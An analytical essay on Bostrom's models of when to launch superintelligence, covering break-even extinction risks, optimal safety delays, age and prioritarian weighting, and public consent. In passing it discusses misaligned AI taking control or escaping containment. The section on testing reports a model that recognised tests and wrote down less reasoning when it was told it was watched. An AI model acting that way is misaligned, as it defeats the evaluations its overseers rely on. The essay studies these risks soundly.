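Ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom allows for this by raising the number of years to a power below one. Studies in health economics usually put the power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he takes 0.74 as a middle value. Doubling the length of a life then makes it about 1.67 times as good. This lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%, because 1,400 years are still worth nearly 14 times as much as 40.

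Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. A power of 0.74 implies that they would be right to refuse, but that they should accept the same bet if the chance of dying were 39%. Most people would surely refuse that too. Either the curve flattens too slowly to describe gambles on one's own death, or people care about things other than how many years they live.

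The gentle curve also has no upper limit, so a long enough life could justify any risk short of certain death. Jones avoids that result for wealth by assuming a limit to how good money can make life. The benefit of more time could be limited too. If the next 40 years would give a person half of all the good that any length of life could give them, no extension would justify a risk above 50%.

An extreme version is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. A 30-year-old who held this view and expected to reach 70 anyway would accept almost no risk for a longer life, though she might still accept some for a better one.

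Bostrom thinks the view seems plausible only because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence against the idea that life loses its value at 70, even in poor health, but we can't infer from it what a year would be worth at 700.

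#### What failure would be like

Some failures could be worse than death, and life-extending technology could make the suffering last for centuries. In a discussion with Bostrom, a reader of the paper who posts as cousin_it argued that people could end up in permanent servitude, especially if powerful people succeeded in making AI loyal to themselves. Another reader replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. But cousin_it thinks rulers also want to feel dominant, and machines might not satisfy that desire.

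If every failure is as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, launching gives an average of 1,400 × (1 − P) − 1,400 × P years, which exceeds 40 only if P is below 49%. If only one failure in ten were that bad, and the rest killed everyone quickly, the break-even risk would be 88%. If every failure were ten times as bad as success is good, it would be 9%. These figures rest on guesses, but they show that even a small chance of an extremely bad outcome can matter more than how likely everyone is to die.

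A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might not cause extinction. It might take control but have no reason to kill everyone, and sparing people might take few of its resources. It might also kill some people and still fail to take control. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the chance that superintelligence is misaligned from the chance that it causes human extinction, and his 97% applies only to extinction. More generally, he suggests treating P as the expected share of the population that would die.

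On that reading, he says, the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%, in which case launching would be worthwhile even if everyone knew that the AI was misaligned. For example, if a misaligned AI killed 97% of people but the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now.

### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

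That result is a strong reason to doubt that life expectancy should settle the question. A reader asked Bostrom to imagine an offer to kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would go up slightly, but almost everyone would think the offer monstrous. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is worse in one respect, because it has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive, whereas the 3% who survived the killing could rebuild.

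Bostrom answered that his first model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He said it could be "highly misleading" to describe that figure as acceptable, and pointed out that his later models include discounting and diminishing value. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives.

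The 97% figure is a break-even point, not a recommendation to accept that much risk. At that level of risk, launching has no advantage even for someone who cares only about expected years.

His other two replies are weaker. A company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone does more than allow technology to progress. And an outcome in which everyone dies is hardly better than one in which 3% survive just because it is more equal.

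The objection is much weaker when the risk is small. Governments approve vaccines that will kill a few people in a million, because far more would die without them, and most people think this is right. For similar reasons, it might seem acceptable to take a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in exchange for a very good chance of ending ageing. The lottery shows that adding up years is a bad rule when it permits mass killing, but leaves open where the limit should be between one in a million and 97%.

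People also want things besides more years for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the question rudely rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, and people often reject strange gambles without much thought. But he is right that it would be paternalistic to overrule them by using a formula to decide what they really want.

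The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Bostrom, saying that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom had considered family ties and thought they might roughly cancel out, because a grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. This may be true of the timing of a launch, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which Bostrom set aside for future work.

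Suppose a woman would give up her remaining 40 years of life to secure humanity's survival, and we count that survival as worth another 40 years to her. Launching then breaks even for her at a 94% risk of extinction (1 − 80/1,440). That seems bizarre for someone who would die to save humanity, but it follows from counting in full each of the 1,400 years she would live if the launch succeeded. If she instead discounts future years at 3%, and still values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her present life, the break-even risk is about 28%. Concern for humanity therefore has a large effect on the risk she would accept only if later years of life count for less.

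### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom prefers to compare launching superintelligence to surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy. The patient in his analogy has advanced heart disease and can expect to live only several more months, with a small but rising risk of dying on any given day. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it will give them many more years in better health.

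The comparison is right that everyone now alive will eventually die unless someone cures ageing, so declining to launch superintelligence does not make anyone safe. An argument that counts the deaths superintelligence might cause but not those it might prevent is incomplete.

But most people are not in the patient's position. On Bostrom's formula, someone with six months to live who could gain ten years would break even at a 95% risk of death, close to the 97% for humanity. That patient has very little to lose, while the average person has about 40 years. A healthy woman of 33 would be reckless to have an operation that killed 95% of patients, even if the survivors lived for centuries. The formula gives similar results for the patient and humanity because it depends only on the ratio between the life people have and the life they could gain.

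Surgeons also know roughly how many patients die during a bypass, because they have performed the operation many times. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so any value of P is a guess. Humanity may have an alternative in specialised AI, as a patient may have other treatments. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that an operation risks only one person's life. If 8.2 billion people each had a separate operation with a 10% chance of death, about 820 million would die and 7.4 billion would recover. If they all shared one gamble, there would be a 90% chance that nobody died and a 10% chance that everyone did. Jones points out that his model treats these as equivalent because each person's chance of dying is the same. He adds that many people feel they are different, and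 that accounting for this could lower the risk worth accepting. After the separate operations, most parents would still have living children and survivors could carry on the work of those who had died, whereas a failed launch would leave no survivors.

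## How long to wait for safer AI while people are dying

A company that could launch a superintelligence today could usually wait and launch it next year instead. If researchers make the system safer in the meantime, the later launch is less likely to kill everyone, but anyone who dies during the year misses the cure for ageing. The best launch date depends on how fast the danger falls and how fast people die.

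### Waiting while humanity is at risk

Binder's 2021 model treats humanity as a single patient. Each year without superintelligence carries a small chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, and a successful launch would remove that danger. Launching carries a one-off risk that falls as safety research advances. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than that year's chance of extinction from other causes.

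Suppose the risk from launching AI falls by 10% a year, from 20% to 18%, then to 16.2%, and that other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity should then launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 29 years. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch much sooner, at a risk of about 9%.

Binder found this gap worrying because publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it made a system just safe enough for a selfish government to launch. This could happen only if the government would otherwise have used the extra time to make the system safer, or lost the chance to launch. If it would have launched a few years later at a risk of 9%, a technique that lets it launch now at 5% is an improvement.

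### Waiting while individuals are at risk

Bostrom uses the same approach but counts the deaths of individuals. As before, m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before the launch and after a successful one. The catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is

P = p0 e^(−rt)

Someone alive today can then expect to live, in total, another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − P)/m1

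years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m1 years they would have afterwards.

At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E. Setting the slope of E to zero gives

rP = m0(1 − P) − m1

The left side is how fast waiting reduces the risk, and the right side is what waiting costs. Solving for the time gives the best wait:

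t* = (1/r) ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

Bostrom again sets m0 at 2.5% a year and m1 at about 0.07%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. The best wait is then about 0.7 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

If a thousand people who face a 20% risk from an immediate launch wait a year, 25 of them die. On average, 20 of those 25 would have survived the launch, so the delay has to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to make up for those 20 deaths. The exact figure is 1.9 points, because the people who wait also get an ordinary year of life, which is worth a little even compared with 1,400 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it drops from 20% to 18% in the first year, so waiting is only just worthwhile.

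Here are the best waits for several rates of safety progress. The waits come from Bostrom, and the last column follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
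| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In the model, if launching the AI initially carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people would die faster than the system became safer, so launching early is better despite the roughly 50% risk. If it falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes nearly all the danger.

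### How fast people are actually dying

The assumed annual death rate of 2.5% is far too high for the near future. It implies 205 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive.

Dividing one by the 40 years that an average person has left gives a constant annual death rate, which would be right if people were equally likely to die at every age. This rate puts many deaths too early, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die several decades from now. The error matters a great deal for whether to wait another year, which depends on how many people die in that year, but little for the choice between launching now and never, which depends on how long people live in total.

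At a death rate of 0.76% and a risk of 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.5 percentage points, rather than the 1.9 needed at the higher death rate. The 0.5 figure and the others below for the lower death rate are recalculated with Bostrom's formula. If the rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait would be about 11 years for a starting risk of 20% and 20 years for 50%.

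The death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older. If it starts at 0.76% and rises by a little under 4% a year, doubling about every 19 years, they have 40 years left on average. This is the same as Bostrom assumes, but the deaths come at more realistic times. The table compares the results, again assuming that safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumption | Starts at 20%, constant 2.5% death rate | Starts at 20%, death rate rising from 0.76% | Starts at 50%, constant 2.5% death rate | Starts at 50%, death rate rising from 0.76% |
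|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 8 years | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 10 years | 11.3 years | 16 years |
| 3% discount, and life twice as good after success | Launch now | 2 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |

Without discounting, the correction lengthens the wait from eight months to eight years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 8%. It's the most important change to the model, and it requires no new view about ethics or AI.

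A lag between the launch and the cure would make the justified wait somewhat shorter. If rejuvenation takes ten years to develop after the launch, the people who die because of a one-year delay are those who would die about ten years from now, when the death rate among people now alive will have risen to about 1.1%. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Medicine that arrived before superintelligence would justify a longer wait, as a later section discusses.

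### Impatience and better lives

Discounting makes people less willing to gamble on a longer life. But if life after the launch would be much better, impatient people want it to start soon. In the last row of the table, where life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, much of the hurry comes from wanting the better life sooner, so correcting the death rate makes less difference.

Bostrom also allows for the diminishing value of extra years. With his original death rate, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the best wait is then 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. The risk at launch would still be 18% and 21% respectively. If safety research made no progress, it would be best to launch at a risk of 50% but never to launch at 80%.

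Some of the longer waits amount to never launching. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, the best wait is 142 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year. Nobody now alive would benefit from that launch unless something else had already extended their lives.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Researchers can study today's models and develop theories, but they can't yet examine the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, one before anyone can build the dangerous system and one after a company has built it but not launched it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, when researchers can test the system and use it to help with their research.

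In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then by 25% a year for one year, by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. A risk of 50% would drop to 35% in under four months and to 26% after 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, it would take another five years to reach 20%.

If the system already exists, the best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years when the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years when it is 80%. Those are exactly the times when the assumed progress slows. So in this model, people should stop waiting when waiting becomes much less useful, but we can't use it to predict when that will be.

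Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should develop advanced AI quickly and then be ready to pause before using it widely. The case for being ready to pause is persuasive if safety research speeds up once the system exists, because a month of studying it could then be as useful as a year of guessing about it.

The first half is less secure. In his scenario, the system is ten years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan under his model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Taking the full ten years before the same pause would lower the risk to about 16%. With the corrected death rate and no discounting, people would live for about 1,070 more years on average under the slow route, compared with 1,025 under the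 fast one. Discounting and the hope of a much better life shift the comparison back towards the fast route.

The model also assumes that the only harm from hurrying is the loss of safety research that people would otherwise have done. But a company that has spent years racing its rivals may find it hard to stop when the time comes. Bostrom notes that the leading company could pause for as long as its lead lasts, but that any lead is currently a few months.

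### Launching when the tests go well

A company could keep testing its AI system and launch early if the results are good or wait if they are bad, rather than choose a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's model of this approach, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the current risk.

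Such tests are good at telling a terrible system from a fairly safe one. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%. The chance that it is the safer kind rises to 83% if it passes one test and 96% if it passes two. But the tests are nearly useless for telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems of both kinds usually pass.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one scenario, it raises the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is still better on balance in the second scenario, because people get the benefits about two years sooner.

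All this depends on the tests being independent and showing how the system really behaves. A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them could pass a hundred in a row, and that would be no better evidence of safety than a single pass. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes something close to this at OpenAI. The company's Astra model recognised tests about half the time. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less.

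Testing also has value only if decision-makers respond to the results, as Bostrom stresses. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that Astra was very good at hacking. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra isn't a superintelligence, and releasing it didn't risk everyone's life in the way launching one might. But a company that releases an AI after an inconclusive test isn't following the policy in Bostrom's model.

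### How fast safety research makes AI safer

In the examples above, a risk that falls by 10% a year halves in about six and a half years. Nobody knows whether the real rate is close to that. This uncertainty is central to the economist Gan's model of how governments could slow AI down, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

In the model, a regulator promises to keep each month's chance of catastrophe below a limit and to delay development by no more than a year, in case a rival catches up. The AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything.

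By the end, the AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan estimates that with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of just over 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as he estimates, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

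He proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original development path. This would take fewer resources than it sounds if, as he assumes, computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late would then have four times as much computing power, so it could repeat the planned research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

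The policy needs safety research to be somewhat more productive than the 57% minimum. If the research is only just productive enough, the policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years. If Gan's estimate of productivity is right, the company can do as little as 7.5 months of safety research first, and customers lose only about 4%.

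If these figures were right, waiting would clearly be worth it. A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, while reducing the risk from 75% to 8% would save 5.5 billion lives on average. But the 75% and the productivity estimate come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

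A danger that halves every 2.9 months falls by about 94% in a year. The two models aren't directly comparable, because the company in Gan's model is putting everything into safety at that point. Still, one rate of progress is more than twenty times the other, and both are guesses. At the faster rate, the best wait in Bostrom's model is a year or two, even if the starting risk is high. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, and the corrected death rate is used, the best wait is eight to fifteen years.

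### When waiting is itself dangerous

The effect of a pause also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan credits Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) with separating risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. For example, a powerful AI that is already running might escape on any given day, so the danger grows with each month it runs. Training a more powerful one is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave, and that danger depends on how much more powerful it is, however long the advance takes.

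Going more slowly without extra safety research therefore makes things worse, because the company takes the same dangerous steps but runs dangerous systems for longer. Pausing all new training avoids new steps while the pause lasts, but the existing systems remain dangerous unless the company switches them off.

Bostrom's basic model counts the risk from AI only at launch, so waiting is dangerous only because people die of other causes in the meantime. But he advises pausing once the system exists, which is when a contained system is most likely to escape. If the system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month of the pause, which the AI Futures Project gives as an example of a limit for one company, the risk over a year would be about 11%. A year's pause would then have to cut a 20% launch risk to less than 10% just to leave people as safe as they would be without it.

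The safety windfall could easily be that large, so this isn't an argument for launching at once. But it does favour doing as much safety work as possible on weaker systems, and keeping the strongest one switched off or tightly contained while researchers study it.

### Whether a pause would ever end

In the models, the wait ends on the best date. Bostrom fears that people might instead keep extending a pause until it became a permanent ban. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are far off, so people postpone the launch, and they do the same on the next date.

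He adds that this could happen even if nobody is being irrational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them has good reason to wait a few more decades. (Political leaders are often well past 60, though, which gives them a personal reason to hurry.)

Opponents of a pause also argue that nobody may ever be able to prove an advanced AI safe, because it could be hiding its intentions. A law that required proof would then never allow a launch. They worry too that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become a permanent tyranny. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

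Supporters of a pause reply that a realistic one would have no fixed length and would end when governments agreed that AI was safe enough or that the remaining risk was worth taking. This answers the point about proof, since governments accept risks from medicines and aeroplanes without proof of safety. It doesn't fully answer Bostrom's point about procrastination, because governments might never agree and nothing would force them to decide.

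How much the risk of a permanent pause matters depends on how dangerous a launch would be today. Suppose the choice is between launching now and announcing a pause of the best length, assuming the corrected death rate and no discounting. If the pause became permanent, people now alive would get only their remaining 40 years. A 7% chance of that is enough to cancel the benefit of pausing if the starting risk is 20%, but it would take a 37% chance if the starting risk is 50%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should therefore worry much less about a permanent ban than someone who thinks the risk is small.

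The first of those figures also depends heavily on counting distant centuries in full. With a 3% discount rate, losing the later centuries would matter less, so pausing when the risk is 20% would be worthwhile unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeded about 36%.

Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading company slows down by itself, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A treaty that covered every country would be much more likely to last too long, because no competitor would be left to end it. The AI Futures Project's plan is a temporary treaty of this sort. According to Semafor's *View*, the plan asks the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years.

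A pause that ended automatically unless governments voted to renew it would help with procrastination, because people who wanted more time would have to explain how they would use it. The break-even rule suggests that, at a risk of 20%, they should have to show that another year would probably reduce the risk by at least half a percentage point, or somewhat more if the cure would take a decade to develop. Estimates that precise don't exist, but if safety researchers learned almost nothing in a year, that would be a reason to stop waiting or to use the time differently.

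### Six weeks in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. About 7.1 million people die in six weeks. The delay would lead to that many additional deaths if it postponed the end of ageing by six weeks and every one of those people would otherwise have lived to benefit.

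The delay's actual toll is probably much lower, because other companies are still training their models. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Between 340,000 and 510,000 people die in that time. Suppose the cure were also two and a half days late and a launch carried a 20% risk. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by about one chance in 27,000 using the corrected death rate, or one in 7,600 using Bostrom's original rate.

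The delay to cures may be longer or shorter than these two or three days. If biologists were relying on Anthropic's next model and no rival model was as good for their work, some of their research could start six weeks late. But if a treatment is already in a five-year trial, a better model might not bring it forward at all.

Even if the cure slipped by the full six weeks, the delay would need to reduce a 20% risk by only about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. Whether it would do so depends on what Anthropic's researchers do with the six weeks, and on whether the company that eventually launches a superintelligence, Anthropic or another, has learned from their work.

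## Who gains from speed, who bears the risk, and who consents

The launch date that is best for humanity as a whole is too early or too late for most people. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying in the next year and a healthy 20-year-old about 0.07%, so the older person is about 70 times as likely to die during a one-year delay.

### The 80-year-old and the 20-year-old

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. By the break-even rule for waiting, another year is worthwhile for the 80-year-old only if it cuts that risk by almost four percentage points. For the 20-year-old, any cut is enough. Her yearly risk of dying is already about 0.07%, the same as it would be after a successful launch, so until she is older, she gives up no safety by waiting.

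The table applies the rule at four ages. It assumes that safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, that a person's chance of dying rises steadily from 0.07% at age 20 to 5% at age 80, and that success gives everyone 1,400 more years of life at today's quality.

| Age now | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Risk at that launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at that launch |
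|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 years | 2% | 26 years | 3% |
| 40 | 12 years | 6% | 17 years | 8% |
| 60 | 4 years | 13% | 10 years | 18% |
| 80 | Launch now | 20% | 3 years | 37% |

With a starting risk of 20%, the eight-year wait calculated earlier for the whole population suits a 50-year-old. A 20-year-old would be better suited by a 21-year wait, which would give her about a 3% chance of dying before the launch and a 2% chance of dying from it, compared with a 20% chance of dying from a launch today. Fewer than one in ten of today's 80-year-olds would still be alive after 21 years.

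If the cure came ten years after the launch, the old would have even more reason to hurry, because their yearly chance of dying would be above 10% by then. But most 80-year-olds would die before the cure arrived, even if the launch were immediate.

How much a person stands to gain from speed depends on more than age. A 25-year-old with a fatal illness is in much the same position as the 80-year-old. Bostrom also includes people who are poor, downtrodden or miserable, because they have less to lose and could gain a very good life. He is describing each person's own interests, and he notes that these may differ from what people say they want. For example, people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or care more about a grandchild than about themselves.

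### Priority to the worse off

A total of everyone's years of life doesn't show who gets them. Many philosophers are prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even if that person gains no more from it than a better-off person would. In Bostrom's example, a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might gain as much from a hundred dollars as a poor man would. A prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor man.

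Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick can't wait for better odds. For example, if three people are aged 20, 50 and 80, the starting risk is 20%, and every year of their lives counts equally, the best wait for the group is about two years. If the 80-year-old's years count double, it is best to launch almost at once.

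Poor countries have young populations, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't give the world's poor a reason to prefer waiting, because their youth doesn't make up for their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. When he compares the years people have left at their actual ages, the gap is much smaller but doesn't disappear.

That supports speed only if the poor would get the treatment soon after the rich. Many poor people are also dying of things existing medicine can prevent. Someone who wanted to help them first could pay for vaccines and clean water, which carry no risk of extinction.

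A deeper problem is that Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If the launch failed, the worst off would be the children it killed, because they would have lived the shortest lives. A prioritarian who judges each possible outcome by its worst-off people would give extra weight to avoiding that failure, and might well want to wait longer than someone who added up the years.

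### Four ways of counting age

Even without that problem, it isn't obvious that old people are worse off than young ones. An 80-year-old has little time left but has already had four times as much life as a 20-year-old. Bostrom considers four ways of judging who is worse off.

On the "years left" view, people who will die soon are worse off. This gives extra weight to the old and favours an earlier launch.

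On the "years already had" view, the young are worse off because they have had less life. This favours a later launch, although concern for other badly-off people, such as the sick, might favour an earlier one. Bostrom thinks this view is mistaken. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he is younger, since without the drug he too will live to 30.

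The "total years" view avoids this result by comparing whole lives, so the two patients have equal claims. Bostrom thinks this view mildly favours speed in rich countries. He expects that if medicine keeps improving at recent rates, people now around 80 will have the shortest lives on average, because younger people would benefit from decades of further progress and centenarians have already outlived nearly everyone. He is unsure about poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

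His conclusion depends heavily on future progress. At today's death rates, a 20-year-old in a rich country will live to about 82 on average, and someone who has reached 85 will live to about 91. Medicine would have to add nine years to the younger person's life before the older one counted as worse off. But if ageing were going to end in 30 years without superintelligence, nearly everyone who is now 80 would die before then, most 20-year-olds would live for centuries, and the total years view would strongly favour the old.

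The last of the four is the "full cup" view, on which life much beyond 70 adds little, so it gives the strongest support for waiting. The old have already lived about that long and lose little if the launch is late. If it is early, the young might never reach 70, which makes them both the worse-off group and the one at risk.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. If 70-year-olds and their friends were healthy, it would be hard to see why their next year should be worth less than the previous one.

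Bostrom distinguishes the idea of a full cup from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, citing John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams. That argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, is that people who die young have missed their fair share of life, so they should have priority for treatment over people who have already reached a normal age. This is a claim about fairness, and it can hold even if an 80-year-old might enjoy another decade as much as anybody. Bostrom adds that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but a full cup would still be 70.

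The fair innings argument is hard to apply to AI because it doesn't settle how long a full life is. By today's standard, an 80-year-old has had a full life and a risky AI launch threatens people who haven't, so humanity should wait. But if a cure for ageing later let people live for a thousand years, those who had died at 80 during the wait would have had very short lives by the new standard. Someone who relies on the argument has to say which standard counts.

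### What patients over 80 wanted

The hospital study that Bostrom cites against the full cup view is *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998). Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals, asking each to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. A patient who valued twelve months in their current health and nine months in excellent health equally was willing to give up three months of life for excellent health.

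On average, the patients would give up 2.3 months of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. Two-thirds would give up at most a month. Many of these must have rated their quality of life below very good, because fewer than a third of all the patients rated it very good or excellent. But 6% valued a year in their current health no more than two weeks in excellent health.

Other people were poor judges of what the patients wanted. When the researchers put the same question to the relatives or friends who would make decisions for the patients, a fifth underestimated their patient's attachment to life by three months or more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up about two weeks less of life than before. Tsevat suspected people adapt to illnesses they once thought unbearable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. His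 team had earlier found that HIV and AIDS patients' answers stayed stable as the disease got worse.

The study included only patients who were well enough to be interviewed and understood the task, so it leaves out people with severe dementia and probably much of the worst suffering. It counts against the full cup view but not against the fair innings argument, which is compatible with old people wanting to live. Tsevat and colleagues also didn't ask about gambles, and a patient who won't give up two months of life for better health might also refuse a 20% risk of immediate death for a much longer life.

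### Parents and children

Bostrom's guess that family ties roughly cancel out also applies to friends, since very old people have often outlived their friends and very young people haven't made many yet.

He is right about the arithmetic if people love the old and the young equally. Each life then counts once for every person who cares about it, so the balance between the generations stays the same. Suppose the three people aged 20, 50 and 80 are a grandson, his mother and his grandmother. Considering only themselves, the grandmother would launch today and the grandson would wait 21 years. If each cared about all three equally, they would all wait about two years.

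But family love often isn't equal in this way. Many parents would die to save their child, and few would accept the reverse. If all three relatives counted each year of the grandson's life double, they would wait about four years, and if they counted it five times, about eight. The grandmother might well agree to wait eight years, even though her chance of living to benefit would fall from 80% to about 53%.

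Bostrom finds a small effect in this direction. If the old are worse off and their interests get extra weight, the people they love, who are mostly younger, get some of that weight too. He calls the effect subtle, but he assumes that the generations care about each other equally.

### Whose permission

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but companies building superintelligence haven't asked for the public's.

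*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares them unfavourably with a reckless taxi driver, because the driver asks his passengers before risking their lives. You are in the back of the taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

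Häggström admits that medical consent is a poor model for a decision that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and much of the technology that made the world richer would never have been built. Without individual vetoes, though, some people will face a risk they refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks more specifically for agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population". He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

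Consent would also have to cover more than one release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström points out that if each new model carried a 2% risk, a few dozen releases (35, to be exact) would make extinction more likely than survival.

The main objection to requiring a majority is that people also die if the majority refuses. An 80-year-old who would gladly accept a 20% risk can't launch a superintelligence for herself. If the majority votes to wait, it does so without her consent, and she will probably die of something a superintelligence might have cured.

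This objection has some force. Suppose everyone votes according to their own life expectancy, and people of about 40, who hold the deciding votes, choose to wait 12 years. The delay raises the chance of living to benefit from a successful launch from 80% to 93% for a 20-year-old in the majority, but lowers it from 80% to 37% for an 80-year-old in the minority.

But the objection doesn't show that anyone may launch without asking the people it would put at risk. A sick man may take a drug that has a 20% chance of killing him, but not one that has a 20% chance of killing everyone in his street, even if he will die without it. His neighbours do him no wrong by refusing. Voters who choose to wait can also change their minds later, though too late for those who have died by then, whereas nobody can undo a failed launch.

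A vote would also leave out children, who would lose the most years if a launch failed. Their parents would have to choose for them, and few parents would agree to an operation with a 20% chance of killing their healthy ten-year-old. The objection does show that a majority that chooses to wait owes something to the people who will die as a result.

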